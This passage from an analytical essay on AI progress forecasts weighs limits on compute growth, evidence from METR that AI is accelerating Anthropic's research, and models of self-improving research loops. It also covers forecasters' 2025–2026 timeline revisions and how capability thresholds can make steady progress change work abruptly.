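The third row assumes what the stall argument claims, that discoveries are as frequent as ever but worth much less. In that case, progress slows by about a third. Even if discoveries became worthless, growth in compute would sustain progress at 59% of the recent pace. Capabilities grow slowly only in the last row, where compute and discoveries both falter.

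More frequent discoveries can also make up for smaller ones. Eight discoveries a year that each bring a 14% gain would add as much progress as four that each bring 29%. A single discovery every four years that brings a gain of about 61-fold would also match that average pace, but progress would come in jumps, and three years without a discovery would be normal.

The fourth row is probably too optimistic, because slower growth in compute would also reduce the value of methods that work best at large scale, such as the Transformer.

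### How long compute can keep growing

People have tried harder to put a date on the financial limit than on any other. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers can't keep scaling up compute at the current rate for much longer than a few years, because doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. For example, if Anthropic's computing bill of close to $40 billion a year kept growing fourfold annually, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast to pay for it.

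The 2026 AI100 report's panel of 12 experts warns about the limits of scaling, and Ana Maria Constantin summarises the evidence. Developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and compute for the most advanced models costs too much. Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its economic impact does not show up in national statistics or companies' returns. Local opposition could also slow construction. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

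This is good evidence that inputs can't keep growing at recent rates indefinitely, but it is less clear from this when growth will slow. Thompson and colleagues also thought in 2020 that compute would soon become too expensive, and spending has grown enormously since. The data shortage hadn't stopped improvement by 2026 either, as OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast that year. The panel doesn't forecast a stall, and expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

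Reinforcement learning may have given progress a boost that is now running out. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and the rest for pretraining. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by more than five. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

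*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that this would return horizons to their old seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. A commenter already saw signs of a slowdown, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon for 80% success lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon had jumped. But the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its earlier pace in June 2026, so either the boost had not run out or faster pretraining was making up for its loss.

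A temporary boost can also have a lasting effect. By the post's estimate, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. Even if growth then returned to its old rate, models would stay about two years ahead of that trend.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the research that leads to new methods. This adds to research effort, so discoveries could come faster even if each one became harder to make.

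The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

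The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates that they improved two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

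Labour is also only one input to research, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now increases research labour about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold increase that Anthropic's staff informally reported. Both figures are rough, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

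### When the loop would speed up by itself

A faster pace does not necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI's improvement of itself would speed up over time even if compute stayed fixed. The loop has three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More research labour increases total research effort.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

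The research-productivity equation gives a simple condition for acceleration. Let *a* be the percentage increase in research labour from a 1% gain in AI efficiency, *b* the percentage increase in total effort from 1% more labour, and *r* the percentage gain in efficiency that 1% more effort eventually brings. The loop speeds up if

*a* × *b* × *r* > 1

Suppose *a* is 1.5, because better models are both cheaper to run and more skilled, and *b* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, the product of all three is 0.75, and each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. If *r* is 2.1, the product is about 1.6, and the loop accelerates. Estimates of *r* range from 0.4 to 2.1, so either outcome is possible.

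Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger, because AI seems to have added a lot of research labour while scores on the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The third stage also looks somewhat stronger, because part of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier. Someone who doubts that AI added so much labour should raise their estimate of the third stage by more, unless hiring or experimental compute explains the faster progress.

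The main objection to the second stage is that researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose each round of research takes one day of thinking and writing code, followed by one day of waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the first day's work ten times as fast, a round takes 1.1 days instead of two, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first day's work took no time, the pace would only double.

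Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme version of this objection, that extra labour hardly helps. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and METR's evidence does not test that. Progress could also be held back if training runs stopped growing, because some methods work only at larger scales. Davidson concludes that the evidence "could still go either way", although fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating.

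The time needed for each round also determines how extreme the acceleration can get. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can become infinite by a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. For example, suppose every round doubles capability and the first takes six months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. If the rounds instead take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (six months divided by the round number), growth is still faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because of training time, growth eventually settles into one doubling a month.

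Beyond the software loop, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two others, in which AI designs better chips or helps build more of them. These could relieve a shortage of compute, but chip production has the longest delays because companies have to build new factories.

### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

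Agents perform much worse on real work than their benchmark time horizons imply, and the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index has required ever larger budgets. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to overcome the yearly fall in research productivity before it could accelerate progress.

If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to the product *a* × *b* × *r*, its current value is between 0.1 and 0.2. When the product is *p* and below 1, feedback multiplies the long-run rate of progress by

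1 / (1 − *p*)

as long as staff and other outside inputs keep growing. Naam's figures would then imply a lasting speed-up in algorithmic progress of only 11% to 25%.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, published almost six weeks after Naam's essay, is much higher. It weakens Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration, but it does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because a product of 0.5, which is below Naam's threshold, is enough to double the rate of progress. A speed-up at one company could also fade, as the boost from reinforcement learning may. There is now fairly strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that the loop exceeds Naam's threshold.

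Neither Naam nor Lambert (2026) forecasts a stall. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly expects at least a year of rapid progress but no sudden takeoff.

### How forecasters changed their minds

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Progress had not stalled, since METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought even faster progress plausible, and much larger training runs had not produced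 any very large jumps.

He also noted that the faster pace could be a single jump from o3, followed by a return to the old trend. Returns from pretraining seemed to be weakening too. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. To reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, they would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a probability of about 25%.

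Progress soon beat this forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 did so again. His reasoning in August was sensible, but a few months of disappointing results did not predict the next few months well.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts in the other direction. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

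The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose for research over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

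METR's report was their biggest single reason. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
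|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI increases their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Running their earlier model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These estimates are not independent, because most rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. If the 1.7-fold figure is too high, several of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues had considered such a speed-up very unlikely, based on their earlier model. They conclude that the model was wrong, but METR's uncertain estimate could instead be too high. They also published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

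Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that others shortened their timelines too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although many sceptics remain. Davidson shifted strongly towards expecting research to be automated earlier, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that this automation would lead to runaway growth.

### Thresholds and short flat stretches

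Steady progress can still change people's work abruptly. Suppose a task costs a company $100 when a person does it. An AI agent's attempt costs $20, including a check of the result, and each failure costs another $600 to put right. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost in dollars is

20 + 600 × (1 − *p*)

The agent saves money once its success rate passes about 87%. If its underlying ability improves at a constant rate, its success rate might rise as follows:

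| Year | Success rate | Average cost with the agent | Cheaper than a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $320 | No |
| 2 | 73% | $182 | No |
| 3 | 88% | $92 | Yes |
| 4 | 95% | $50 | Yes |

For two years the company has no reason to use the agent, so someone who saw only how the company works would think AI had stalled. In the third year the company could give the agent every such task, even though the agent improved no faster than before.

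The threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. If each failure cost only $100, the agent would be worthwhile at any success rate above 20%. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a commenter pointed out that programmers can check much of an agent's work and undo its mistakes, whereas military operations allow much less room for error. This helps explain why AI changed programming early. In March 2026, Lambert described AI tools as "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs", but the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at almost the same rate before and after that winter.

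AI research could have a threshold of its own. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work on a project, the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. Automating the last tenth could speed it up far more than automating any earlier tenth. But nobody knows how high a benchmark score this would take. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough for an automated coder.

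For forecasts, a short flat stretch matters much less than a long one. Suppose there is a 4% chance that progress has just entered a plateau, in line with the rough base rate from other technologies. A plateau would produce six flat months 90% of the time, but noise and the timing of new models would also produce them 20% of the time without one. After six flat months, the probability of a plateau is

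(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2)

or about 16%. If the chance of reaching some milestone by a certain date is 50% without a plateau and 5% with one, the overall forecast falls only from 48% to 43%. Four flat half-years in a row would raise the probability of a plateau to about 94% if the chance results in each were independent. In practice they would be partly related, so the true figure would be lower, but two flat years would still be much stronger evidence than six months.

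Short bursts of progress deserve similar caution. METR compared a year of Anthropic's progress with earlier periods and had access to internal data, so its finding is better evidence than one impressive model. But a forecast for the whole field should give considerable weight to the lower estimate of 1.4-fold.
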